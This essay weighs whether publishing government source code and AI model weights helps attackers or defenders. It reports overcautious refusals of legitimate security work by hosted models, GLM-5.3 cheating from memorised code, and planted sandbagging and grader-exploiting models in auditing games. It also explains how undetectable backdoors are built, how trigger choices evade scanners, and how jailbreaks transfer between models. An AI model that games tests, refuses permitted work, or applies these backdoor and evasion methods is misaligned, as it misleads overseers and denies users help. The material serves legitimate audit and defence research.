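The security firm ControlPlane provided an example in November. *Researchers ‘god-tier’ flaws and leaked credentials in UK government’s open source codebases* (Kobie, 2026) reports that the firm's researcher Chris Nesbitt-Smith used Claude models to scan 349 public codebases from 33 public bodies and found problems in two-thirds of them. The Planning Inspectorate, which decides planning appeals, had left a working login credential in a public repository for 18 months. The credential gave access to all the sites on its SharePoint, Microsoft's system for storing and sharing documents.

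Both sides can cite this case. An outsider could find and report the credential because the code was public. But for 18 months any attacker could have found it too, and it would have been much less dangerous in a repository that only staff could read. The Digital Service says that publication doesn't create weaknesses. This is fair for a missing check, which is in the running program either way, but wrong for a password, which becomes a weakness largely because somebody published it. The owner has to replace a published password even after making the repository private, since someone may already have copied it.

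### Neglect and time to repair

The Digital Service warned that private repositories can give a false sense of security and make repairs seem less urgent. This is plausible, and it fits the poor record of closed-source network appliances. But Microsoft keeps its source secret and still fixes a huge number of flaws, and the Planning Inspectorate's credential shows that an owner can neglect public code. Money, staff and deadlines probably affect repairs much more than whether the repository is public.

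Defenders of closure answer that it gives the owner time to fix flaws. How much time depends on λ. If an attacker would need a week to find a flaw with the source and λ is 2, withdrawing the source gives the owner one more week. That week could help an owner that already has a list of serious flaws and a team working through it, but it is of very little use to an owner that has not started looking.

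Public bodies can find flaws quickly when they try. *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* (Muncaster, 2026) describes government departments testing frontier models on their own systems in or before June. By December, a programme called Project Dromos had found more than 1,300 flaws across 18 departments, according to *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences* (Chapman, 2026). An owner can run tests like these whether or not it publishes its code, and can then fix the flaws instead of delaying their discovery.

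A temporary closure is easiest to defend when the owner says what it will check and when it will finish. NHS England said neither. The Digital Service warned that closure can become "a one-way door", because private code diverges from the public version and becomes harder to publish safely. Six months of further withdrawals seem to support that warning.

### A small service with one maintainer

Suppose a council runs a website where 300 people who care for disabled relatives can book a few hours of paid help. The site stores their addresses and the times they will be out. One programmer maintains it one day a week. The code has been public for three years, and no outsider has reused it or reported a flaw.

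The service fails the minimum standard even before anyone writes a threat model, because nobody can fix a serious flaw that becomes known while the programmer is on holiday. Under the guidance, the council must either find someone to cover for the programmer, perhaps from a team it shares with other councils, or shut the site down. If it finds someone, it can then answer the guidance's three questions.

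The attacker is more realistically a criminal than a foreign government, which is unlikely to care about this site. The criminal runs an AI agent over thousands of public repositories and looks for any service that leaks personal data. When searching took days of skilled work, the site was probably too small to bother with. Machine auditing removes much of that protection because it takes far less work.

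Publishing the source code lets the criminal find the site through a bulk search and test an attack on a private copy, so the first suspicious request the council receives may be the one that works. Without the source, the agent would have to probe the live site, where automatic limits on requests might stop it. If the site has no such limits, the programmer may not notice the probing until the following week.

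We can use Anderson's model to compare the benefit of closing the source code with that of an audit. Suppose past checks of the code amount to 100 tests, the criminal runs another 100, λ is 4 and K is 1. The table shows how many flaws the criminal would expect to find.

| | No new audit | Council runs 1,000 tests and fixes the flaws first |
|---|---|---|
| Code public | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| Code private | 0.22 | 0.02 |

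Closing the code cuts the number to about a third, and the audit cuts it to about an eighth. These figures are only illustrative, and the private row assumes that the criminal has no copy. If an archivist has already copied the repository, closing it doesn't protect code that hasn't changed since.

The realistic path to harm is that the agent finds a missing check like the one in the clinic program and downloads every booking, and the criminal sells a list of homes with the hours when a disabled person will be alone. This path is specific and credible, but it exists whether or not the code is public, and publication only makes it shorter. On a strict reading, the guidance therefore gives the council no exception. It would be different if the code contained rules for detecting false claims, because publishing those would show people how to avoid detection.

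The strict answer seems right for the long run but too strict for the first few weeks. Nobody else uses or checks this code, so the council would lose almost nothing by making it private while it audits the code and fixes what it finds. The Digital Service would reply that every small service could make the same argument, until private code became the default. The council can meet most of that objection by setting an end date, say six weeks away, after which the code becomes public again unless somebody senior signs a new threat model.

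## Can auditors find flaws in published weights as they do in source code?

Auditors can find some hidden flaws in published weights, but their methods are less reliable than those for source code, and none can rule out a well-hidden backdoor. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI agent could find behaviours planted in 56 models. The agent succeeded in about 36% of attempts by chatting with the models, and in 58% with the best extra tool. Flaws in weights are also harder to repair, because they can't be fixed by adding a missing line of code.

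### Why auditors can't just read the weights

Suppose the clinic's email-sorting model puts messages from older patients at the bottom of the queue. If an ordinary program did this, somebody would have had to write the rule, and an auditor could find the line. The model has billions of weights instead, and no single weight contains the rule. AI agents can audit the code that loads the weights, but that code is the same whether or not the model is biased.

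The auditor can instead test how the model behaves. She can send pairs of invented messages that differ only in the patient's age and compare where the model puts them. This works well if she already suspects a bias about age. If she doesn't, she can try to make the model reveal the bias. For example, she can write the first few words of its answer and let it continue (prefilling), or have it write the patient's next message instead of its own reply.

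If she has the weights, she can also examine the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. Auditors train simple classifiers, called probes, to recognise patterns in the activations, such as one that indicates the patient is old. Sparse autoencoders split the activations into features that people can often label. In steering, auditors add a chosen pattern to the activations to see how the answers change. Activation oracles are language models that describe another model's activations in words.

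An auditor could also search the training data for the examples that caused the model's bias, but many developers who publish weights keep the data private.

### Is chat access enough?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors who can only send inputs and see outputs will miss too much. There are too many possible inputs to test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and they are unlikely to guess a backdoor's trigger. They also can't study the system's parts separately, so if a hosted model refuses a request, they can't tell whether the model or a filter in front of it refused. A developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much, because its explanation often doesn't match how it reached the answer.

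Casper and colleagues argue that examining a model's activations could help show that a flaw is absent, whereas chat tests can only show that a flaw exists, by producing an example. They imagine an auditor who worries that a model panders to its users' politics. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, the model would have no basis for pandering. That would be much stronger evidence that the flaw is absent than any number of conversations in which the model didn't pander.

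The argument is less useful when the information does leave a trace, as a patient's age almost certainly would, because a trace doesn't show that the model uses the information. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with a planted trigger that made them switch from English to French or German. Some internal features distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch.

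*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends chat tests as the necessary minimum because they show what the actual system does, and the auditor doesn't need a theory of how it works inside. Google made a stronger claim in 2021, telling the European Union that testing inputs and outputs would always be better than direct access to source code for verifying an AI system's performance. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated, but when they wrote, there was also little direct evidence that auditors with more access found more hidden flaws.

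### The auditing games

In an auditing game, one group trains a model with a hidden flaw, and other groups try to find it without knowing what it is. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known such game. They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal of getting high scores from the automatic graders that developers use in training, including by exploiting the graders' mistakes.

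| Teams | Access | Found the hidden goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Three teams | Weights and training data | Yes, all three |
| One team | Messages to the model only | No |

This result fits Casper and colleagues' argument, but it is weak evidence. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the one without access. The losing team lacked both the weights and the training data, so the game doesn't show which of them mattered.

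In July 2025 Anthropic tried the same game with AI agents. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent with chat, data-search and interpretability tools found the hidden goal in 13% of runs. It tended to settle on an early guess and stop looking for others. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and had another process combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

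Four independent runs with a 13% chance each would have a 43% chance of at least one success. Since Anthropic pooled many agents, they probably missed some of the same flaws, or the combining step discarded some correct answers. A hundred such audits may therefore give much less than a hundred times the benefit of one.

Anthropic found that both the interpretability tools and the search of the training data were key to winning the game. In one run, the agent used an interpretability tool to guess that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by talking to the model. But Anthropic tested the agents on the same game it had used to develop them, which may have inflated their scores. Someone who downloads only the weights would also lack the training data that the agents searched.

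Another game concerned sandbagging, when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) found that chat access was not enough to identify the sandbagging models. This is unsurprising, because an auditor who sees only a bad answer can't easily tell whether the model could have given a better one.

### What AuditBench measured

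AuditBench allows a better comparison because it has far more models and repeats each audit. Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weights model from Meta, to each have one of 14 behaviours. One version flatters its users, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to people who say they are Anthropic researchers.

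Sheshadri and colleagues taught each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with invented documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, using a weaker and a stronger method, which made 56 models in total. They added this second stage because many models confessed without it. Models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts at first, and on about 2% after the stronger training.

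The auditor was an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most configurations it had one extra tool. At the end it could make ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right. The table shows some of the results, averaged over all the models.

| Auditor's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
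| Chat and automated prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat and automated writing of user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and automated text completion | 58.0% |

In the automated versions, a helper model wrote many varied prompts and returned all the results. Without that help, the same three techniques were no better than chat, because the auditor used them too little or used them badly. In text completion, the model continues raw text without the usual conversation formatting.

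On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, the five tools that read activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models given the stronger training, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. Steering a model towards honesty often made it admit to faults it didn't have, and the auditor wasted time investigating them.

Results varied a lot between models. The agent found one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs by chatting with it, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which pointed to features about AI governance, and in 14 with an activation oracle. But automated prefilling, which doesn't read activations, worked in 15. For the model that favoured Anthropic researchers, none of the tools that read activations helped. When the agent had this model write users' messages, the model invented users who said they worked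 at Anthropic, and the agent found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

These results seem to support Google's side of the argument, but publishing weights can still help outside auditors by giving them access to text completion, the best tool in the test. Sheshadri and colleagues class it as a black-box tool because it doesn't read activations, but it requires control over the exact text that the model receives. Hosted chat services usually add conversation formatting to that text, which anyone who downloads the weights can leave out.

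The success rate with that tool is 1.6 times the rate with chat alone. This ratio is a very rough counterpart to the source-access factor for software, and it falls within the 1.1 to 3 range that the tests on binaries suggest. The ratio would probably change with a better auditor. Haiku 4.5 is a small model by current standards, and a stronger agent might make more use of noisy internal evidence or need it less.

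AuditBench also gives little evidence about false alarms, because every model in it has a planted behaviour. An auditor who thinks a model is too flattering can't prove it with a crash, as she could with a memory error, and somebody has to decide how much flattery counts as a flaw. Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones, because narrow training tends to change a model's activations in a small, readable way.

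*How to train your model organism* (2026) tested an auditing agent on medical models with planted biases, which are closer to the clinic's problem. The agent found racial bias most often, then gender bias, then age bias. Its success in chat-only audits correlated strongly (0.79) with how often the bias appeared in a model's written reasoning. An outsider may therefore be able to detect a bias through chat alone if it appears in that reasoning, but could easily miss one that doesn't.

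### Can a backdoor be impossible to find?

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors are undetectable in a precise sense. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company wants to sell loan applicants a tiny, secret change to their applications that guarantees approval.

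The first theorem covers an auditor who can only send the model inputs and see its outputs. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), the company can put a backdoor in any model so that no efficient auditor can find an input on which it differs from the honest version. The company adds a part that checks for a digital signature hidden in small details of the application, such as the last digits of the loan amount. Only someone with the company's secret key can produce a valid signature.

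Publishing the weights makes a big difference here, because an auditor who can inspect them would easily discover the part that checks signatures (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026, *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*).

The second theorem covers an auditor who has the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple network with one hidden layer, which classifies an input x by

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) )

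Here ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. An honest trainer picks every gᵢ and bᵢ at random and learns only the wᵢ from data.

A dishonest trainer picks a secret key k, then picks each gᵢ so that ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding k to an input then shifts the angle inside every cosine by about half a turn, plus whole turns that have no effect. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term changes sign, so the sum does too, and "refuse" becomes "approve".

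The gᵢ still look random unless the auditor checks them against k. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can tell this network from an honestly trained one, assuming that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on similar assumptions. The change to the input can be small, because k alters roughly d^ε of x's d entries, where ε can be any number above zero. With 10,000 entries and an ε of 0.25, that is about ten.

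The theorem doesn't cover the models that people download. Its proof requires a layer whose weights come from a known random distribution, but training a modern model adjusts all the layers. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that nobody can write down the corresponding distribution for a pre-trained model, so there is no clear standard of what "honest" weights look like. The theorem also applies to classifiers rather than language models that write text, and it addresses cheating by the trainer, not accidental flaws.

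*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes a further weakness in the lattice-based construction. Somebody without the key can efficiently find misleading inputs at least as strong as the ones the key provides, so the key gives its owner no real advantage, even though the backdoor is undetectable.

Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger result for deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must be random and stay fixed during training, the later layers must neither greatly amplify nor greatly shrink differences in what it passes on, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. The trainer can then plant a key that makes two very different inputs produce almost the same output. Even an auditor with unlimited computing power could barely distinguish these weights from honestly trained ones. Most language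 models don't meet these conditions.

Eggen and colleagues built a similar backdoor into two modern kinds of image classifier. None of the five defences they tried removed the backdoor without making the model unusable. They conjecture, but haven't proved, that nobody can detect it in practice.

Auditors have a better chance when the attacker only poisons the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who plant a backdoor purely through the labels on training examples, by marking which inputs should set off the hidden behaviour. If ordinary training can teach a model to recognise the trigger from those examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples can use the same training to learn to recognise it too.

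Kaneko confirmed this pattern in experiments on four language models. However, the proof doesn't provide a way to get the labelled examples, and a defender may have none before an attack. It also doesn't apply when a dishonest developer tampers with the random numbers or edits the weights directly, as in the constructions by Goldwasser and Bogdanov and their colleagues.

### Scanners for published models

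Most real attackers may not use anything so sophisticated. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner for open-weight models that looks for simpler backdoors. It relies on three habits of such models:

- The model tends to memorise the examples that taught it the backdoor, and will often repeat parts of them when a tester gives it only the special markers that normally frame a conversation.
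- When the trigger appears, the model attends to it almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and its answers become much less varied.
- Parts of the trigger, or garbled versions, often work as well.

The scanner extracts memorised text from the model, picks out suspicious phrases, and scores each phrase by how strongly it produces these signs. Auditors don't need to know the trigger or the hidden behaviour in advance, or retrain the model. They need the model files, so outsiders can't use the scanner on a hosted model.

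According to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*, Microsoft's scanner detected 36 of the 41 models (88%) whose backdoors produced a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Six other models wrote insecure code when triggered. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of these six.

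Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of correctly clearing all 13. The rate matters for a site that hosts many models. If a site hosted 10,000 models and ten had a backdoor, the scanner would find about nine of the ten. But even a 1% false-alarm rate would also flag about 100 clean models, and somebody would have to investigate them all.

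The scanner also depends on the model repeating its poisoned examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter, not a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to the backdoor, and that output wouldn't have triggered it. This suggests that an attacker could avoid detection by using a topic or situation as the trigger, though the experiment didn't test Microsoft's complete scanner.

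Other detectors monitor the model while it runs. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) compared several on increasingly well-disguised backdoors. When the trigger was the user's job, which the model had to infer from context, two detectors that read activations did little better than chance. A method that doesn't rely on activation patterns was almost perfect, and it also worked on a model trained specifically to evade detectors. Attackers haven't yet had much time to train models to evade that method.

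### Repairing a model

A reviewer can check the one-line fix to the clinic's letter program by reading it. To correct a model's bias against older patients, a developer has to train the model further, which changes many weights at once. Nobody can confirm by reading the new weights that the bias is gone or that the model's other behavior is unchanged, so the clinic has to test the model again.

Further training can also fail to remove the cause of a flaw. Casper and colleagues point out that an auditor with only chat access can do little more than supply examples of bad behaviour to train the model on, and that this training may hide the symptom or introduce new problems. In Anthropic's earlier experiments with backdoored models, which Microsoft cites, several kinds of ordinary safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour.

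Repair works much better when someone has identified the trigger. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that generate text by filling in masked words. Its detector caught 99.3% of attacks on average while wrongly flagging 5% of clean inputs. Retraining with the identified trigger then cut the attack's success rate from 95% to 1%, with little loss of ordinary ability. This is encouraging, though most language models write from left to right instead.

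Users can sometimes disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that adding random noise to each input and averaging the results cancels small malicious changes to the input. The user has to know roughly how small the changes are, and too much noise makes the model useless. They also prove that a dishonest trainer can rebuild any network so that gradient descent, the usual method of further training, doesn't change it. The backdoor based on signatures can survive further training in this way, but they leave open whether the one based on lattices can.

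Adding an outside filter is quicker than retraining the model. Within an hour of learning about a trigger phrase, the clinic could block every message that contains it. But if the trigger is a writing style or a topic, an attacker can keep producing new messages that fit it, and blocking them one by one will fail. The filter also protects only the organisations that install it.

Old copies of flawed software remain in use too, as with the clinics that waited until June, but switching to a repaired version may take users more work with weights. If the clinic had trained the flawed model further on its own letters, installing the repaired version would discard that training. The clinic would have to repeat the training on the new weights and test the result, and anyone who had built on the clinic's version would then have to do the same.

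A repaired model may also help attackers find the original flaw, as a software fix does. Sheshadri and colleagues mention earlier work in which an AI agent compared a model's activations before and after further training. It was much better at identifying what the training was about than agents that could only prompt the model. An attacker could presumably compare the flawed and repaired versions in the same way, then look for users who still run the flawed one.

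### Attacks that carry over to other models

Published weights help attackers as well as auditors. An attacker who has the weights can calculate how each small change to an input would affect the output, and so search for inputs that produce the wrong behaviour. An attacker without them has to rely on trial and error.

An attacker may also be able to search a published model for attacks and use them against a private one. Casper and colleagues noted in 2024 that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 had been found this way. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) considers this a major weakness of closed models, because at the time nobody had a method for finding inputs that worked across many different requests on large hosted models without using another model's weights.

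Most of the measurements concern inputs that get past a model's safeguards. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) cites early results on three models that are now very old. In those results, inputs made on small open models worked more than 45% of the time on GPT-4 and the first Claude, and more than 85% of the time on GPT-3.5.

*JailBound* (2026) searched for such inputs on an open 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family, then tried them on other models. On ten other Qwen and Llama models, between 24% and 57% carried over. Google's Gemini models were in the middle of the overall range, and models from Anthropic and OpenAI were at the bottom. Attacks still carry over, but how often depends heavily on the target. These figures come from a single source model, and an attacker might do better with one that is larger or more similar to the target.

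Similarity probably matters most when one model descends from another. *One Leak Away* (2025) found that access to a base model's internal activity helps predict which misleading inputs will also work on models fine-tuned from it. A company that privately adapts a published model is in much the same position as a vendor whose closed program contains open-source components.

Defenders can run the same searches on the published base model and train their own version to resist what they find. They can also use the similarity between models. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* explores using small models to screen inputs before they reach a larger one. How much either approach helps depends on whether defenders search before attackers do, as it does with code, and on whether the extra training works against inputs that nobody has tried yet.

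## Do published weights help attackers more than defenders?

Published weights probably help attackers more than defenders at first, if the model is good at finding and exploiting software flaws. An attacker can use the model as soon as he downloads it, and its developer can't monitor how he uses it or withdraw his access. A defender who finds a flaw with the same model still has to get a fix written and installed. But the visible damage from open models has so far been smaller than many people feared, and nobody has measured the net effect.

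### Why software flaws are a poor guide

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text-writing model, but held back the weights of the larger versions because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI called this staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the computer-security practice of telling a vendor about a flaw before telling the public. People who published similar models also drew on computer security, arguing that malicious people could easily build such models anyway, that defenders needed to study them, and that security through obscurity doesn't work. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and published their version to show that withholding the weights was futile.

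Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned against applying these conclusions outside software. They argued that software flaws are unusually well suited to disclosure because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates can carry it to users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding a flaw themselves, so secrecy protects people less.

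Other fields lack such easy repairs. HIV, for example, had no vaccine. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that openness probably improves security less in AI than in computer security.

They also thought publication would most help people who can use a discovery but couldn't make it themselves. If the model can hack, publishing it would probably help moderately skilled criminal groups more than government hackers with their own tools or complete beginners.

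### Compared with what?

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues agreed that developers can't recall published weights or reliably monitor their use, and that users can train the safeguards away. But they argued that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond that of closed models or older technology such as web search. They looked at seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and scams, and found that most studies had not clearly measured marginal risk.

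*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) describes a six-step method for assessing the risk that published weights add. The analyst specifies the threat, works out the risk and the defences that exist without open models, presents evidence of what the weights add, considers how hard it would be to defend against that addition, and states the uncertainties and assumptions.

The answer depends heavily on the baseline. When the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026, criminals could already download GLM-5.2, so on one reading the added risk was only the difference between the two models. The added risk would look much bigger compared with a world without open models.

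The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. If ten releases in a row each raise the risk by a tenth, it ends up about 2.6 times as high. The report therefore says companies or regulators should decide how much total risk is tolerable before they measure the marginal risk, which is the amount each release adds. It adds that better defences could keep the marginal risk low even as models improve.

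Shevlane and Dafoe had already rejected the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They told researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That is the right question for a government, but a single company can't choose what its rivals publish. Comparing its release with what others will publish anyway therefore gives a more accurate picture of the effect of its own decision.

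### When the published model is itself an auditor

A model that audits code is closer to the software case than GPT-2 was, because much of the harm it does depends on flaws that people can repair. Fake reviews written with GPT-2 work when readers believe them, and a software patch can't prevent that. Suppose a criminal uses a downloaded model to find the missing check in the clinic's letter program. The vendor could have used the same model to find it first and fixed it by adding one line.

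A researcher who discloses a flaw affects one program and usually warns its vendor. Publishing an auditing model is more like disclosing every flaw it can find in every program people audit with it, without telling the vendors what the flaws are, even though each one needs its own fix.

Fixing flaws also addresses only part of what attackers can do with such a model. Repairing the letter program won't stop the criminal if he gets into the clinic with a stolen password. Joshua Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* argues that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy. A privately run agent could help with many tasks at once, including breaking in, keeping access and spreading through a victim's network.

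Based on earlier waves of technology, Kapoor and colleagues considered the marginal risk of published weights low for automated vulnerability detection. That was reasonable in early 2024, when a language model added little to what an attacker could do with a fuzzing tool. AI agents have since found severe flaws that fuzzers had missed for years, so it is now better to measure the marginal risk against what attackers can do with hosted models.

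Publication therefore matters most to the people whom hosted services turn away. If a hosted model's safeguards stopped every attacker and no defender, publishing an equally good model would mainly help attackers. In practice, safeguards miss some attackers and block some defenders. Claude Fable, for example, refused to help Madhavapeddy investigate a flaw he had just fixed in his own library. Defenders gain more from an open model when hosted models refuse more legitimate work.

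Biological misuse is different because defenders often can't use the same knowledge to make a quick repair. A vaccine can take years to develop, or may never be developed. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that the model answered sensitive biological questions much more often than US models did, though less often than other Chinese models. The test recorded whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether its answers were correct. Developers also can't easily publish a general model's skill at auditing code without its knowledge of biology, because the same weights contain both.

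### How far behind are open models?

If the best open models are weaker than the best closed ones, defenders may have better tools than most attackers for a period. Researchers measure that period by finding the closed model that a new open model matches and counting the months between their releases.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far leading open-weight models trail the frontier on cyber tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). Epoch AI published Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* in October. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) covered newer models but measured general ability, not hacking.

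| Measurement | Open model | Roughly equal closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| CAISI, combined cyber score | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Barry, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | best closed models at the time | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, general ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | 2 months at release |

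AISI used 70 short tasks to test separate skills, such as finding a flaw or analysing a binary. Their difficulty ranged from a level suited to someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security to one suited to an expert with over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

The network tests require a model to carry out a whole attack by itself. One of them has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. AISI considers these results weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. A model can also get stuck because it plans badly over a long task, even if it has the hacking skill. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results don't show that any of these models could break into a well-guarded company.

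The lag of four to seven months that AISI found is shorter than the six to ten months it measured for open models released between January and September 2025. Epoch's later figure doesn't necessarily mean that the gap has widened again, because Epoch and AISI seem to have measured it differently. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe GLM-5.3 as matching the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago", which suggests that Epoch counted back from October. AISI counted the time between the two models' releases. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release in late August would make Epoch's figure about five months.

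A short lag can still mean a large difference in skill. CAISI gave models 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, together with the patches, and scored how far each model got towards a complete exploit. GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Mythos Preview 57%, although Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview only two months earlier. By August the difference was much smaller. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

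Tests on public code may also overstate a model's ability to find flaws. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an experiment in which the security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model's answer drew partly on code it remembered from training. Remembering the original code helps a model spot what someone has changed, but not find a flaw that was already in the original. Irregular saw closed models do the same thing, so the problem may distort absolute scores more than the gap between open and closed models.

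Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released on 4 November, was 64 days behind the closed frontier at release and 93 days behind by 3 December. Its lag on cyber tasks may not be as short. CAISI put GLM-5.2 about six months behind in general ability but only four months behind on cyber tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* instead gives a general lag of four months in May and a longer cyber lag in October. Kimi's result is still a reason to plan for a gap of a few months rather than a year. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

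### What happened with GLM-5.3?

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, the company announced on 14 August that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls. During that time, only selected security partners could use the model. Z.ai also said that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them of high or critical severity, and offered to scan open-source projects. It admitted that it couldn't control how people changed or used the weights once they were public.

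Z.ai then released the weights under the MIT licence, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their models that are best at exploiting flaws.

On 17 September CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Twelve days later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, but acknowledged that it could also help defenders.

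They work for Anthropic, which sells access to closed models and competes with Z.ai, so it benefits if customers and governments think open models are dangerous. It also chose the techniques and ran the comparison with its own products. But other tests had similar results. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios and completed three at least once. Its predecessor refused none of the ten exploit-building tasks CAISI gave it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 also refused none of the offensive hacking tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish its test.

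CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, even when testers used well-known tricks to get around its safeguards. But it helped when the task looked like ordinary security work, and most steps in a real attack can look like that.

The difference between 64% and 100% hardly matters to a skilled attacker, who can try again, and anyone who runs the weights themselves can remove the safeguards. CAISI therefore treats its results from prompts alone as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse the model. Better safeguards would still stop some careless or unskilled people, so Z.ai's two weeks of work may have had some value.

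Hosted models are not secure either. According to The Next Web, Far.ai found hundreds of prompts that could get past the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on many kinds of request. Their owners can block such a prompt for everyone once they learn of it, but Z.ai can't do that for downloaded copies of GLM-5.3.

Hosting companies may still have some control over how people use a model after its weights are published. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights, too many for an ordinary computer, so many users will rent servers or use a company that hosts the model. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could work with hosting companies to monitor use. A criminal can avoid those companies by buying or stealing computing power, but this costs more and takes some skill.

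### What do defenders gain?

Defenders can run an open model on their own machines, so they can audit private code without sending it to another company. A hospital or a bank may be unable to use AI auditing otherwise. Defenders can also adapt the model to their own systems, and nobody can withdraw their copy.

Open models also cost less. At the developers' advertised prices, one of AISI's long network tests cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did worse. A volunteer project could repeat an audit many times at that price, but attackers save the same money.

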